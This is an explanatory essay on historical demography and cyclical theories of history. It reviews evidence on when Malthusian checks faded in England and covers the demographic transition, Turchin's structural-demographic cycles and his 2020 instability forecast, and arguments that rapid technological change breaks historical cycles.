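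### When did births and deaths stop following wages?

Flat wages don't prove that Malthus's mechanism was at work, since they could have other causes. A better test is whether births rose and deaths fell after wages went up. This is difficult to test because, as *Malthus in state space* (Anderson and Lee, 2002) points out, wages, births, deaths and population all affect one another. An epidemic kills workers and so raises the survivors' wages, while higher wages should reduce deaths. A simple comparison of wages with deaths mixes the two effects.

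Nicolini (2006), in *Was Malthus Right?*, estimated how births and deaths moved in the ten years after an unexpected rise in wages. To separate cause from effect, he assumed that births hardly respond to a change in wages or deaths within the same year, because pregnancy takes nine months. He made a similar but less secure assumption about marriages. He used Wrigley and Schofield's population data and Allen's London wages, and divided the record into three periods of a hundred years.

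Between 1541 and 1640, a typical wage rise reduced deaths over the next ten years by a total equal to 17 per cent of an average year's deaths. After 1640 the effect was close to zero. The same rise increased births by 5 per cent of an average year's total in the first period and by 11 per cent between 1640 and 1740, but reduced them by about 9 per cent after 1740. Nicolini concluded that both of Malthus's checks had disappeared before the middle of the eighteenth century, well before wages began their long rise.

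Other studies give different dates. *From Malthus to Solow* (Crafts and Mills, 2009) used Clark's wages and found no positive check, and a preventive check that broke down in the mid-seventeenth century. But in 2020 Crafts and Mills found that births had responded to earnings up to 1850. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in earnings raised the birth rate by about 8 per cent before 1760 and about 5 per cent afterwards. The same rise lowered the death rate by about 4 per cent before 1760, but the effect after that was too small to detect reliably.

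*Malthus and the Industrial Revolution* (Rathke and Sarferaz, 2014) lets the strength of each link between variables drift over time, rather than looking for a structural break, a date when the rules behind the data change. It finds that wages affected population growth until the nineteenth century, though the way they did so changed.

| Study | Higher wages reduced deaths | Higher wages raised births |
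|---|---|---|
| Nicolini | Until about 1640 | Until about 1740, then the reverse |
| Crafts and Mills, 2009 | Never | Until the mid-seventeenth century |
| Crafts and Mills, 2020 | Until about 1760 | Throughout, but less after 1760 |

When Crafts and Mills put Allen's London wages into their later model, births still rose with wages after 1760, so the choice of wages does not explain why Nicolini and the 2020 paper disagree. A more likely reason is that births increased in the late eighteenth century for reasons unrelated to pay, while London wages stagnated. Crafts and Mills's model allows the underlying birth rate to shift in this way, but Nicolini's does not, so his result may reflect this coincidence rather than an effect of wages.

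The studies suggest that the link between wages and population faded gradually rather than ending suddenly, with deaths ceasing to follow wages before births did. But the fading was uneven. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, whose results Crafts and Mills summarise, used records from 404 individual parishes and found that deaths responded strongly to wages in the late sixteenth century, hardly at all in the late seventeenth, and strongly again between 1701 and 1750. An observer in 1700 with the same figures might have concluded that wages no longer affected deaths, just before the effect returned. Deseau adds that wages probably returned to their old level only slowly even when the mechanism was working, because populations take generations to adjust. A century of data is therefore often too short to show whether wages were returning slowly or not at all.

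### The race after 1760

Births can rise even after they stop following wages. In the late eighteenth century, English people began to marry younger, and fewer stayed single. Quarantine and vaccination reduced deaths from epidemic diseases, especially smallpox. Crafts and Mills estimate that these changes together raised annual population growth by more than one percentage point. Growth peaked at 1.5 per cent a year at the end of the Napoleonic Wars.

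By their estimate, the economy could absorb population growth of only 0.4 per cent a year without wages falling before 1760, and 1.5 per cent afterwards. They got these figures by rearranging the escape condition, dividing the growth rate of technology by the strength of crowding (the exponent a in the model). Technology grew by 1.28 per cent a year in the earlier period and 1.65 per cent in the later one, while the strength of crowding fell from about 3.2 to 1.1. If only technology had changed, the economy could have absorbed population growth of about 0.5 per cent a year after 1760.

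On these figures, most of the escape came from crowding doing less harm. The estimates are very imprecise, and the standard error on the later figure for crowding is twice the figure itself. But Bouscasse and colleagues also find that land came to matter less, as one would expect, since a cotton mill needs far less land per worker than a farm. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi, in *Puncturing the Malthus Delusion*, find that the share of English workers in agriculture fell rapidly between the early seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, so the shift away from farming was under way long before the mills. The escape probably involved a change in how the economy worked as well as faster invention.

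Crafts and Mills also simulated what would have happened if the population had surged while the economy worked as it had before. By 1840, earnings would have fallen to 12 per cent of their 1780 level. They don't consider this realistic, since famine or some other drastic response would have come first. Their model also ignores any effect of population on invention. Still, the result suggests how much danger England was in. Actual earnings were slightly higher in 1840 than in 1780, and without the surge they might have doubled.

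Technology offset population growth in some parts of England but not in others. Between 1770 and 1840, the population of industrial Lancashire rose by about 370 per cent and real wages rose by 23 per cent. In agricultural Dorset, the population rose by only 80 per cent, yet real wages fell by 25 per cent, so Malthus's forecast was still a good one for farm labourers there four decades after the *Essay*.

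### Why families became smaller

Wages could rise much higher only once population growth slowed. Fertility in England and Wales peaked in 1871. In England, annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 then fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. The Malthusian model could account for faster technological progress but not for this transition, because in the model richer people raise more children. Today the poorest countries have the fastest population growth.

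Galor and Weil try to explain both the old pattern and its reversal with one model. Parents divide their time between earning a living and raising children. Poor parents must spend most of that time earning enough to eat, so a higher wage leaves them more time for children, as Malthus would expect. Above a certain income, parents give children a fixed share of their time and choose between having many children with little education and fewer children with more education.

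In this model, that choice depends on how fast technology is changing. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn them by watching their parents, and school adds little. When methods change quickly, the parents' experience goes out of date and education becomes more valuable. Suppose a parent gives 20 per cent of their working time to children, and each child takes 10 per cent. The parent has two children, and because the model gives each child only one parent, the population doubles in a generation. If schooling takes another 10 per cent per child, the parent has one child and the population stays level.

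Educated children grow up to speed up invention, which makes education even more valuable. Galor and Weil assume that a larger population also speeds up invention, because it produces more ideas and more demand for them. Slow population growth over thousands of years could therefore have brought the end of the Malthusian balance closer while wages hardly moved. Once the population was large enough, technology improved fast enough for parents to start educating their children, and that balance disappeared. For a time, rising incomes still led to faster population growth. Galor and Weil call this period the Post-Malthusian regime, and it ended when the shift towards smaller families outweighed the effect of income.

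The timing of English schooling fits this account. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, those born in the early 1850s about five, and those born around 1900 nine. But something else could have caused both the increase in schooling and the smaller families. Economists have proposed several possible causes, including higher pay for women, which means mothers give up more income when they spend time on children. The link from population to invention is also in doubt, since Crafts and Mills found no evidence of it in the English data in 2009. If they are right, population growth would not have helped anyone predict the break.

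### What a careful reader could have noticed in 1798

A reader of the *Essay* in 1798 had no wage index and no census, since Britain held its first in 1801. But they could have seen that Malthus was using evidence about passion to draw a conclusion about births. Births also depend on marriage and on the decisions of married couples, both of which varied, so births could fall even if passion stayed as strong as ever. Nicolini finds that by the second year after a rise in wages there were 1.41 extra births per thousand people but only 0.58 extra marriages. He infers that many married couples were already controlling when they had children. No one in 1798 could have made that calculation, but anyone could have known couples who had married late to avoid poverty.

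Malthus had taken his rate of population growth from American experience, but his limit on harvests was a judgement about what seemed possible. A reader could also have seen signs that this limit might be too low. Inventors had been taking out noticeably more patents since the late 1750s, James Watt had patented his steam engine in 1769, and the share of workers in farming had fallen long before. These signs justified concluding, as Yudkowsky's weak inside view allows, that wages might escape the old pattern if invention kept speeding up. They did not show when that might happen, or suggest that families would become smaller, because birth rates were rising at the time.

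In 1800, after a sharp rise in grain prices, real earnings were 18 per cent lower than in 1780. Anyone who extrapolated from these recent figures would have become more confident in Malthus's forecast shortly before it began to fail.

Malthus became less gloomy as he gathered more evidence. Campop (2025), the Cambridge group that studies the history of population, explains that he came to see preventive checks, not deaths, as the main limit on population in England and some other European societies. If couples delay marriage to protect their standard of living, production can grow faster than population and the gains can last. Malthus kept his mechanism but no longer thought it made poverty inevitable in every society.

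### Where the model still holds

The model works best where technology doesn't improve. A herd of deer on an island has a fixed area of grazing and no way to improve it, so A never grows and the condition for escape is never met. Unless predators or disease keep its numbers lower, the herd grows until hunger brings births and deaths into balance. Malthus applied his law to animals and plants as well as people, and it has held up much better for animals and plants.

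Among people, the nearest equivalent is an isolated farming community with little trade and no new methods, where more children still mean less land for each. Few poor countries today are so cut off. Galor and Weil warn that their account of Europe does not fully apply to countries developing now, which can import existing technology. These countries can also import medicine, so their populations have grown far faster than Europe's ever did, even where people are poorer than nineteenth-century Europeans were. England's path from 1600 to 1900 is therefore a poor guide to when their wages will rise, although the condition for rising wages is the same.

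## How cyclical theories of history work

Cyclical theories of history hold that states, or whole civilizations, rise, decline and rise again, so someone who knows where a society is in the cycle can predict what comes next. In these theories societies never settle into a lasting balance, whereas in Malthus's model a population that grows too large falls back until births and deaths are equal, and then stays there. Forecasting with a cyclical theory requires knowing what recurs, what causes it to recur and how long each cycle takes. Some of the best-known theories omit at least one of these.

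### Stages in a fixed order

The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, described a cycle of governments. Kingship decays into tyranny, so the nobles overthrow the tyrant and set up an aristocracy. Aristocracy decays into oligarchy, and the people replace it with a democracy, which decays into mob rule until a strong man takes over and the cycle restarts. He thought each government decays when power passes from its founders, who remember the abuses they overthrew, to their children or grandchildren, who take power for granted and misuse it. Polybius did not say how many years a full cycle takes.

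In the early eighteenth century, Giambattista Vico of Naples proposed that nations pass through an age of gods, an age of heroes and an age of men. In the last age, people govern themselves by reason but eventually become so selfish that society falls back into barbarism and the cycle restarts. Inayatullah, who studies large-scale theories of history, quotes a comparison of Vico's stages to an estuary, where fresh and salt water mix over a long stretch. Because the stages blend, they can't have exact lengths. Vico also did not think they were inevitable.

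In *The Decline of the West* (1918–22), Oswald Spengler was more definite, giving each culture a life of about a thousand years, divided into seasons. In his account, a creative culture hardens into a mass civilization ruled by money, turns to imperialism and finally dies. Only the sequence recurs, in another culture. Polybius named a cause that someone could look for, whereas Spengler relied on comparing cultures to living things. By Bartha's standard, that comparison has no prior association unless something in an old culture wears out as organs do in an old body.

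### Challenge and solidarity

The British historian Arnold Toynbee argued that a civilization's fate depends on how it responds to challenges such as invasion, poor land or internal divisions. A creative minority finds answers and everyone else follows. When that minority runs out of answers and holds on to power by force, the civilization breaks down. Challenges recur because each success leads to a new one. Toynbee set no fixed length for a cycle and did not think decline was inevitable. His theory is hard to use for forecasting because historians usually infer that a society failed a challenge from its later decline.

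The fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun gave a clearer cause for the cycle. People in the desert survive only by relying on one another, which gives them a strong group solidarity that he called *asabiya*. This solidarity enables them to conquer a rich city whose rulers have lost theirs. Once in power, they no longer need one another, and comfort weakens their solidarity. Ibn Khaldun thought that a family's prestige lasted about four generations, and that a dynasty normally lasted three generations of forty years, or 120 years, before another desert group took over.

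Since victory destroys what made it possible, this cycle would end if no hardy groups were left outside the cities, or if rulers found another way to keep their soldiers loyal. The theory becomes much vaguer when applied outside the desert. Inayatullah suggests that the new Bedouins might be Japan and its fast-growing neighbours, but also the environmental and women's movements.

Peter Turchin has done more than anyone to turn the idea of historical cycles into a theory with measurements. Scheidel (2026) notes in *Toward a new universal history?* that Ibn Khaldun has been a prominent influence on Turchin's thinking.

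### Why a delay produces a cycle

*Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies* (Turchin, 2009) examines whether human populations respond to crowding only after a delay. If they do, they can grow past the number of people the land can feed and then fall well below it.

Suppose a valley can feed 4,000 people, and its population grows when it is below that number and shrinks when it is above. For example, a population 10% below 4,000 grows by 10% in the next generation. Starting from 2,500, the population grows to about 3,440, then 3,920, then 4,000, and stays there. Now suppose people respond instead to how crowded the valley was one generation earlier. If it had 2,000 people then and has 2,500 now, the population grows to 3,750, 5,160 and 5,480, falls to 3,900 and 2,460, and then starts growing again. Without any outside cause, it reaches its next peak six generations after the first,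 or about 180 years later if a generation lasts thirty years.

### One turn of the secular cycle

In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Turchin and Nefedov develop a theory that the sociologist Jack Goldstone first proposed to explain revolutions. They divide each cycle into four phases and date these phases for medieval England.

During expansion, from 1150 to 1260, land is plentiful. The population grows, rents are low and the state becomes stronger.

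During stagflation, from 1260 to 1315, the population outgrows what the land can produce. Prices rise, real wages fall, and poor people move to the towns, where they riot over food and pay. Landowners benefit from cheap labour. Turchin explains in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History* (2013) that more people can then afford to join the elite, and existing members get used to spending more. Good positions do not increase as fast as the number of candidates, who form rival networks and compete for the state's rewards. Turchin calls this elite overproduction and considers it one of the most reliable predictors of state collapse.

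The state also needs a larger army and bureaucracy as the population grows. It tries to raise taxes, but elites and commoners resist, and costs grow faster than revenue. Eventually the state goes bankrupt and loses control of its army. Rival elites rebel, some with popular support, and central authority breaks down. England's crisis phase, from 1315 to 1400, included the Great Famine, the Black Death and the Peasants' Revolt.

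Disorder then keeps the population low. Birth rates fall, people flee, and vagrants carry disease between places that had little contact before. Peasants farm only the fields near a stronghold, so the land feeds fewer people. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* adds that people living at subsistence are too weak to withstand a famine or plague, so the population falls far below the number the land could support.

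England's depression phase lasted from 1400 to 1485, although Malthus's model would predict a quick recovery after a plague, when labour is scarce and wages are high. Turchin and Nefedov attribute the delay to a surplus of elites, who kept fighting over what was left until war, poverty and loss of status had reduced their numbers. In England, the last round of this fighting was the Wars of the Roses. A smaller elite can unite behind a ruler, and the population starts to grow again.

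The Black Death is hard to fit into this account because it reached England from abroad. Turchin argues that epidemics strike more often in these phases. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a less crowded England would have escaped the plague.

### Measuring the pressure

For states in the distant past, Turchin relies on counts of unrest. His index for Rome and France combines the length, intensity and scale of each disturbance, which a team of historians coded for the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin in the 1930s. For China he uses the number of civil wars, peasant risings and major outbreaks of banditry. In an April 2026 post listed on his website, he proposes coin hoards as another measure of instability.

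Turchin had to change the theory to apply it to modern countries. He accepts that population growth will not cause starvation in rich industrial states, so he replaces that step with the more general claim that wages fall when there are more workers than jobs. In these states, the number of jobs depends on technology, investment and trade as well as land.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the index they use for the United States, the Political Stress Indicator. It multiplies three quantities:

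- Mass mobilisation potential = (1/w) × share of people living in cities × share aged 20 to 29
- Elite mobilisation potential = (1/ε) × (e/s)
- State fiscal distress = (public debt/GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

Here w is the typical worker's wage divided by GDP per head, and ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per head. e is the elite share of the population, and s is the share who work for the government. The debt figures come from the US Treasury. Distrust is measured by surveys on how often people trust the government in Washington. The index starts in 1958 because those surveys began that year.

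Because the quantities are multiplied together, moderate changes in each can produce a large change in the index. Suppose w falls by 20 per cent, while elite numbers, debt and distrust each grow by 50 per cent. Mass mobilisation potential rises by 25 per cent. Lower wages might raise the elites' share of output from 50 to 60 per cent, but with 50 per cent more elites sharing it, their average income falls by 20 per cent. Their larger numbers and lower incomes raise elite mobilisation potential by about 88 per cent. Fiscal distress rises by 125 per cent. The index becomes more than five times as high.

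Turchin and Korotayev calculate e, the elite figure in this index, from the wage rather than from a count of elites, assuming that the elite's share of the population grows whenever w is below a certain level. The same wage series therefore affects both the first and the second quantity, so the index contains less independent evidence than it appears to.

### The forecast for 2020

In a February 2010 letter in *Nature* that cited his book with Nefedov, Turchin wrote that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He listed four warning signs in the United States: stagnating or falling real wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, too many young graduates with advanced degrees, and rapidly growing public debt. All four trends had changed direction in the 1970s.

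Journalists later gave the forecast a more precise date, with Chan (2020), in *TIME*, describing it as a prediction of major upheaval beginning around 2020. That date comes largely from a second, shorter cycle. Turchin (2012) analysed 1,590 incidents of American political violence since 1780 and found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. He suggested that people who have lived through such violence avoid repeating it, but that their grandchildren have forgotten what it was like.

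Three peaks give only two intervals, which is little evidence for a fifty-year rhythm. There was also no peak around 1820. According to Live Science's *Will the US Really Experience a Violent Upheaval in 2020?*, Turchin explained that wages and employment were so good then that there was no reason for violence. This may be right, but if good conditions can cancel a peak, a missing peak is no longer evidence against the rhythm.

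Turchin and Korotayev assessed the 2010 forecast using a database of political events in many countries. They counted anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes of more than 100). In the United States, both became about ten times as frequent after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. Both also increased in France, Italy and Spain. They finished the analysis in January 2020 with data that ended in 2018, so the results don't include the effects of the pandemic or the protests over George Floyd's death.

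The forecast deserves credit for correctly predicting that unrest would rise. Unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted a further decline. Fortune (2024) wrote that it was hard to disagree with Turchin in hindsight.

But the letter did not specify how to measure instability or how large a rise would count, and Turchin helped to choose the measures ten years later. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in America were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. This pattern fits poorly with a theory about violence and state breakdown. The similar timing in five countries could also have a common cause outside the model, such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the ease of organising protests online. Turchin and Korotayev say their index leaves out influences from abroad, and they had full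 models for only two of the five countries.

### Who counts as an elite?

Outside critics have focused on elite overproduction. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* argues that Turchin changes his definition of an elite to suit the period, sometimes using income and sometimes rare positions such as elected office. If the elite are university graduates, they are doing well. Only about 5 per cent of recent American graduates are unemployed, and graduates are no more likely to be overqualified for their jobs than they were three decades ago. If the elite are people who want the few most prestigious positions, there have always been too many of them. New history PhDs outnumbered academic jobs about as badly in the 1970s as they do now.

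Compact magazine published a related objection to Turchin's comparison of elite competition to musical chairs, in which the number of players grows but the number of chairs does not. Congress has a fixed number of seats, but the number of technology executives and corporate lobbyists can grow. Turchin's best evidence is about elected office, where the number of positions is fixed. In 2020, 36 candidates each spent at least $1 million of their own money running for office, compared with one in all of the 1990s.

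Persuasion's most damaging criticism is that Turchin's model shows instability rising in four northern states before the Civil War, but his own count of riots and similar events there peaked around 1825 to 1835 and then fell. A defender could say that the model was right about the danger, since the war came anyway. But then riot counts are a poor guide to how close a country is to breaking down, and the 2020 assessment relied on them.

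In *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), Zeng, Blank and Schroeder offer a rival account. They accept that growing inequality leads to political tension, but see populism in America and Europe as a gradual shift rather than a crisis. They point out that poorly paid groups with high status have long existed without causing instability. Their own model predicts trouble where fewer workers support more old people, above all in China, whose working-age share they expect to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050. The number of Chinese graduates is also rising steeply, so the theory of elite overproduction predicts trouble there too. The two theories make clearly different predictions only for countries where one pressure grows without the other. Zeng and colleagues do not test the theories on such countries. They extend recent trends in a straight line to 2050,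 and suggest forecasting tournaments to compare such models in future.

Turchin has defended his choice of evidence by explaining that the theory covers only some variables. It does not cover Treasury bonds, for example, and many other things affect the murder rate, so he does not expect it to follow the cycle closely. This is a reasonable answer as long as he decides which variables the theory covers before looking at the data.

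### Greer's stronger claim

Turchin accepts that a technological advance can postpone a crisis, and that models of modern states must differ from models of ancient ones. The American writer John Michael Greer, by contrast, argues in *Perched on the Wheel of Time* (Resilience, 2017) that every civilization grows and declines through the same series of stages, "regardless of scale or technological level".

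Greer's main evidence is Spengler's success as a forecaster. Spengler expected modern democracies to turn into plutocracies because they had no defence against the power of money. Those left out would then rally behind charismatic leaders, as poor Romans did behind Julius Caesar. Greer thinks this happened in 2016, when a rich man broke with the American establishment and promised to help those it had neglected.

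Many of Greer's readers object that something new might break the pattern this time. He calls this an argument from ignorance, and notes that people say nobody can know the future when he predicts decline, but never when someone else predicts progress. One reader argued that unique individuals such as Isaac Newton send history in new directions. Greer replied that someone with Newton's gifts born a century earlier would probably have become a theologian, because the problem Newton solved was not yet ready to be solved. Greer thinks every well-documented civilization has had a thinker who played Newton's part, such as Pythagoras in the classical world.

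Greer is right that his opponents should apply the same doubt to forecasts of progress. But the objection that "something might turn up" is much weaker than showing that a particular cause of past declines has changed. His evidence is also incomplete, because a populist leader in the predicted phase supports the theory only if such leaders are rarer in other phases. Athens had famous demagogues in the 420s BC, more than a century before what Spengler considered the winter of the classical world.

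### Cycle, recurrence or choice of cases

In a true cycle, each phase helps to cause the one that follows. House fires recur in every large city, but they don't form a cycle because one fire does not bring about the next, so knowing the date of the last one helps very little in forecasting the next. Turchin and Korotayev therefore advise forecasters to measure the pressures behind the next outbreak of violence rather than count the years since the last one.

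The lengths of the cycles show why counting years would not work. The table uses the dates in Turchin and Nefedov's chapters.

| Cycle | Whole cycle | Expansion | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1150–1485 | 335 years | 110 | 85 |
| England, 1485–1730 | 245 years | 95 | 20 |
| France, 1150–1450 | 300 years | 100 | 50 |
| France, 1450–1660 | 210 years | 70 | 30 |
| Rome, 350–30 BC | 320 years | 170 | 100 |
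| Rome, 30 BC–AD 285 | 314 years | 122 | 32 |
| Russia, 1460–1620 | 160 years | 70 | 50 |
| Russia, 1620–1922 | 302 years | 180 | 17 |

Turchin's first American cycle, from about 1780 to 1930, is shorter than any of these. If cycles can vary this much in length, a historian could fit them to many irregular series by choosing where each one starts and ends. Patterns also appear by chance. In a random series, one value in three is higher than both its neighbours, so random figures grouped into 25-year intervals would show a peak about every 75 years. Turchin groups figures for Rome and France into intervals of this length and sees a fifty-year saw-tooth in them.

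Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have examined with the theory, and admit that the earliest tests were partly circular because Goldstone had used the same data to build it. Later studies used new data, but most still began with a known breakdown, so they cannot show how often the same pressures built up without one. A useful exception on the list is Britain in the time of the Chartists, the mass movement for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s, when the pressure was present but the state survived.

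A better test is to look for the feedback itself. In a 2005 guide to the method, Turchin recommends measuring how fast each variable changes and checking whether the level of another variable helps predict that change in data held back from the analysis. If the theory is right, a crowded country should become less stable, and an unstable one should then lose people or stop growing. In an article reproduced in Isegoria's *Not Psychohistory, Cliodynamics*, Turchin reports that all eight cycles had several times as many uprisings and civil wars per decade when the population was falling as when it was growing. The theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if wars simply killed people. Evidence from before each breakdown is more useful because it can show whether crowding, elite rivalry and debt came first. Forecasters can also use it to check each link separately in a changed society,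 as Turchin did when he replaced the shortage of land with a shortage of jobs.

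## The argument that fast technological change breaks historical cycles

Sceptics see repairs such as Turchin's switch from land to jobs as a warning. If technology keeps changing what drives a cycle, earlier turns may be a poor guide to the next. Many people hold a loose version of this view. Turchin complains that policy makers treat each crisis as unprecedented because the world is changing so quickly, and that this leads them to repeat old mistakes. A more careful version has four premises:

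1. A cycle recurs only if something returns a society to nearly its earlier state.
2. Whatever does this depends on conditions such as the food supply, the cost of violence and the speed of communication.
3. Technology changes those conditions, mostly without reversal.
4. Technology now changes them within less than one turn of the cycle.

If all four are true, forecasters cannot use past cycles to predict the next one. A crisis could still occur, and it might resemble an earlier one, but they could not expect it merely because earlier societies had one at the same stage.

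Ibn Khaldun's cycle of dynasties is a simple example. It could continue only while desert groups could defeat a city's army. Artillery needed foundries and steady taxes, which settled states had and nomads mostly lacked. During the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, settled states subdued the nomads across most of Asia. Comfort may weaken rulers as much as it ever did, but nomads can no longer overthrow them.

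### How much changes in one turn

A secular cycle lasts very roughly 250 years. Robin Hanson estimates that the economy doubled every 900 years in the farming era. At that rate, an economy grows by a factor of about 1.2 over one cycle (2^(250/900)). If it instead grows by 3 per cent a year, the factor is about 1,600 (1.03^250).

Nobody knows whether growth of 3 per cent a year can last for 250 years, but world output grew faster than that in the twentieth century. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) reports that it rose by about 3,700 per cent, or 38-fold, over the century. Growth of 3 per cent a year would have produced only a 19-fold increase. Much of the rise came from population growth, but output per person still grew almost tenfold.

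Whether past cycles are a useful guide depends on the pace of change relative to the length of the cycle. At 3 per cent a year, an economy grows as much in six and a half years as the agrarian economy did in 250. Shops and factories sometimes build up too much stock and then cut their orders until they have cleared it, which may take three or four years. Technology changes little in that time, so the last few of these cycles are still a reasonable guide to the next.

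Output is only a rough measure, because an economy can grow enormously without affecting what drives a cycle. The valley that illustrated delayed population cycles shows what happens when growth does affect it. Suppose the valley can feed 4,000 people at first and farming then improves. If the number it can feed doubles every 900 years, the population still peaks every six generations. If that number grows by 3 per cent a year, the peaks disappear, because the population in this model can at most double in a thirty-year generation while the food supply grows 2.4-fold. After four generations the valley has about 12,000 people and could feed almost 140,000. Even if the food supply grows by only 1 per cent a year, the population rises in every generation.

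In *Is Modernization Really Unique in the History of Human Development*, Lempert (2019) argues that modern technology differs from ancient technology only in degree. Oil lamps changed how the ancient Greeks experienced day and night long before electric light, and Roman roads brought distant peoples into contact long before aeroplanes. He thinks industrial societies are still subject to the old patterns of rise and fall, with modern bureaucracy as one possible exception. His examples are a good reason not to treat every invention as a break with the past. But a difference of degree is enough to end the cycle in the valley model, where only the growth rate of the food supply changes.

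### A ratio can return when a level cannot

The premise that a society must return to nearly its earlier state is too strong if it means that everything must return. Bostrom points out that a closed system with finitely many possible states must eventually stop changing or repeat itself, but human history is far too short for this to apply. A cyclical theory therefore has to specify which features return.

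In Turchin's model of the United States, the features that come back are ratios. Leaving out a time lag and random error, Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, writes the real wage as

W = a(G/N)ᵅ(D/S)ᵝCᵞ

G/N is GDP per head, D/S is the demand for labour divided by the supply, and C stands for the social norms and political power that affect pay. The exponents set how strongly each factor acts. If α is 1, dividing both sides by GDP per head gives

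w = a(D/S)ᵝCᵞ

where w is the relative wage that appears in his stress index. GDP per head has dropped out. A country could become fifty times richer, and its relative wage would still return to an old value whenever the balance between jobs and workers did, as long as norms and political power were also the same. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that growth alone makes a cycle impossible.

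The answer does not explain what would restore the balance between jobs and workers. In medieval England, famine, plague and war restored it by killing workers. Turchin calls his American model "dynamically incomplete" because it covers how pressure builds but not how violence later reduces it. Even if the model fit the rise in pressure perfectly, it would therefore support only that half of the cycle. He uses other models for the full cycle.

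Turchin's account of the first American cycle suggests that legislation can also help wages recover. He discusses the immigration restrictions of 1921–24 among the changes in the cycle's last decades. A law that keeps workers out can raise wages much as a plague did, but without the deaths. However, Congress could have rejected the restrictions, whereas overcrowding leads to hunger without anyone having to choose it. A cycle that depends on legislation to end is therefore less certain to end, and it is much harder to forecast when it will.

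Long before industrialization, reform could also interrupt a crisis. Hoyer and colleagues (2025) use Turchin's theory to examine four crises that societies softened by structural reform, including one in early Republican Rome. Technology is therefore only one of the things that can interrupt a historical cycle.

### Can forecasters refit the cycle?

A defender of cycles can accept that technology changes the strength of each link and estimate the new strengths from recent data. Turchin did this for the United States. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* (Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2017) applied his version of the model to Britain.

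Refitting works well for links that act quickly. Eighty years of annual figures contain many rises and falls in the demand for labour, so a statistician can estimate how wages respond. But the same figures cover less than half of a 250-year cycle, so they cannot show how long a full cycle takes in an industrial society. Turchin counts only one complete American cycle. The links may also change while the data accumulate. A link estimated from figures for 1930 to 2010 is an average over an economy that went from assembly lines to the internet, and it may not describe the start or the end of that period well.

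Small errors of this kind can matter a great deal. Turchin warns that in large, complex models a slight change in one parameter can produce very different behaviour, which is partly why he prefers simple ones. A refitted model may give useful warning of pressure over the next decade, but it is not reliable for forecasting a century ahead.

### Rivalry for a fixed number of places

Some causes of conflict don't seem to depend on any particular technology. Only one candidate can become president, whether candidates travel by horse or by plane, so they form coalitions, promise rewards to supporters and attack rivals. Economic growth does not end this competition. Turchin argues that rivals also compete through conspicuous spending, which raises the income people think an elite life requires.

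This is a strong objection to the premise about conditions, but rivalry alone doesn't make a cycle. Constant competition for office cannot explain why some decades are violent and others calm. A cycle requires the number of disappointed candidates to grow and later shrink, as it did in fifteenth-century England, where war and ruin reduced it. A law graduate who fails to enter politics today can usually find other work. Technology and wealth therefore affect how long a surplus of candidates lasts, even if ambition stays the same. Conflict still tends to increase when there are more candidates for each position, but without a fixed interval between crises.

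Joseph Tainter's explanation of collapse, which Bostrom summarises, is also fairly independent of any one technology. Societies solve problems by adding officials, roads, armies and colonies, until they reach a point where each addition costs more than it brings in. This could happen to a society with computers. But computers let one tax official do the work of many, so a new technology can move that point. Knowing when Rome reached it would not help to locate it today.

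The argument is weaker against the shorter, fifty-year swing in violence. Turchin reports in *Research Program* that ancient Rome and medieval and early modern England, France and Russia show the same combination of long and short cycles as the United States. If the short swing occurs because grandchildren forget what their grandparents lived through, its length depends on the length of a human generation, which technology has not changed much. But the evidence that the short cycle exists is thin.

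### Could the old conditions come back?

A weakness of the premise that technology mostly moves one way is that two or three centuries of rapid growth cannot rule out a later decline. Bostrom points out that people in the rising part of a very long cycle would also see steady progress, even if decay were going to return everything to where it started. Some regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods.

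Every collapse on record has been local. When one society lost its skills, others kept theirs, and the survivors or their successors could relearn what had been lost. Restoring pre-industrial conditions now would take a collapse across most of the world. Bostrom thinks that nuclear weapons, environmental damage and the growing dependence of countries on one another might make such a collapse possible.

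Output per person grew almost tenfold in the twentieth century, so a collapse would have to destroy about 90 per cent of it to return incomes in 2000 to their 1900 level. For comparison, Bostrom cites the Stern Review, a report for the British government, which estimated that unchecked climate change would be equivalent to losing 5 to 20 per cent of consumption per person. Even after a 90 per cent loss, the survivors would probably still know that germs cause disease and that fertiliser increases harvests.

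The argument that a collapse will restore the old conditions can also be circular. Someone who expects a collapse because earlier civilizations fell at this stage is assuming that their record still applies, which is the point in dispute. A nuclear war could certainly cause a collapse, but the cycle would not have predicted it. The old record is still worth keeping in case of a collapse, because a world of small farms and poor transport might behave much as earlier ones did.

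Technological change might also slow down. In his Resilience essay, Greer mocks hopes that new kinds of nuclear reactor will avoid the problems of the old ones, since nobody has built a working example. He thinks most new technologies are more complicated and less satisfactory than what they replace. If he is right, technology could stop changing quickly, and a future society might go through several cycles under steady conditions. But those conditions would include modern medicine and weapons, so people would have to learn the new cycle by watching it.

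### Can civilization collapse again and again?

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible long-term futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a lasting plateau and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has radically changed human life. In repeated collapse, a global civilization falls and people rebuild it, in a cycle that never ends.

Few causes could make civilizations collapse again and again without end. The cause would have to affect every advanced civilization, since otherwise a lucky one would escape, and it would have to be too strong for any of them to realistically overcome but too weak to kill everyone. Bostrom concludes that endless collapse needs a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", which would keep civilization within a narrow range as a thermostat does with temperature.

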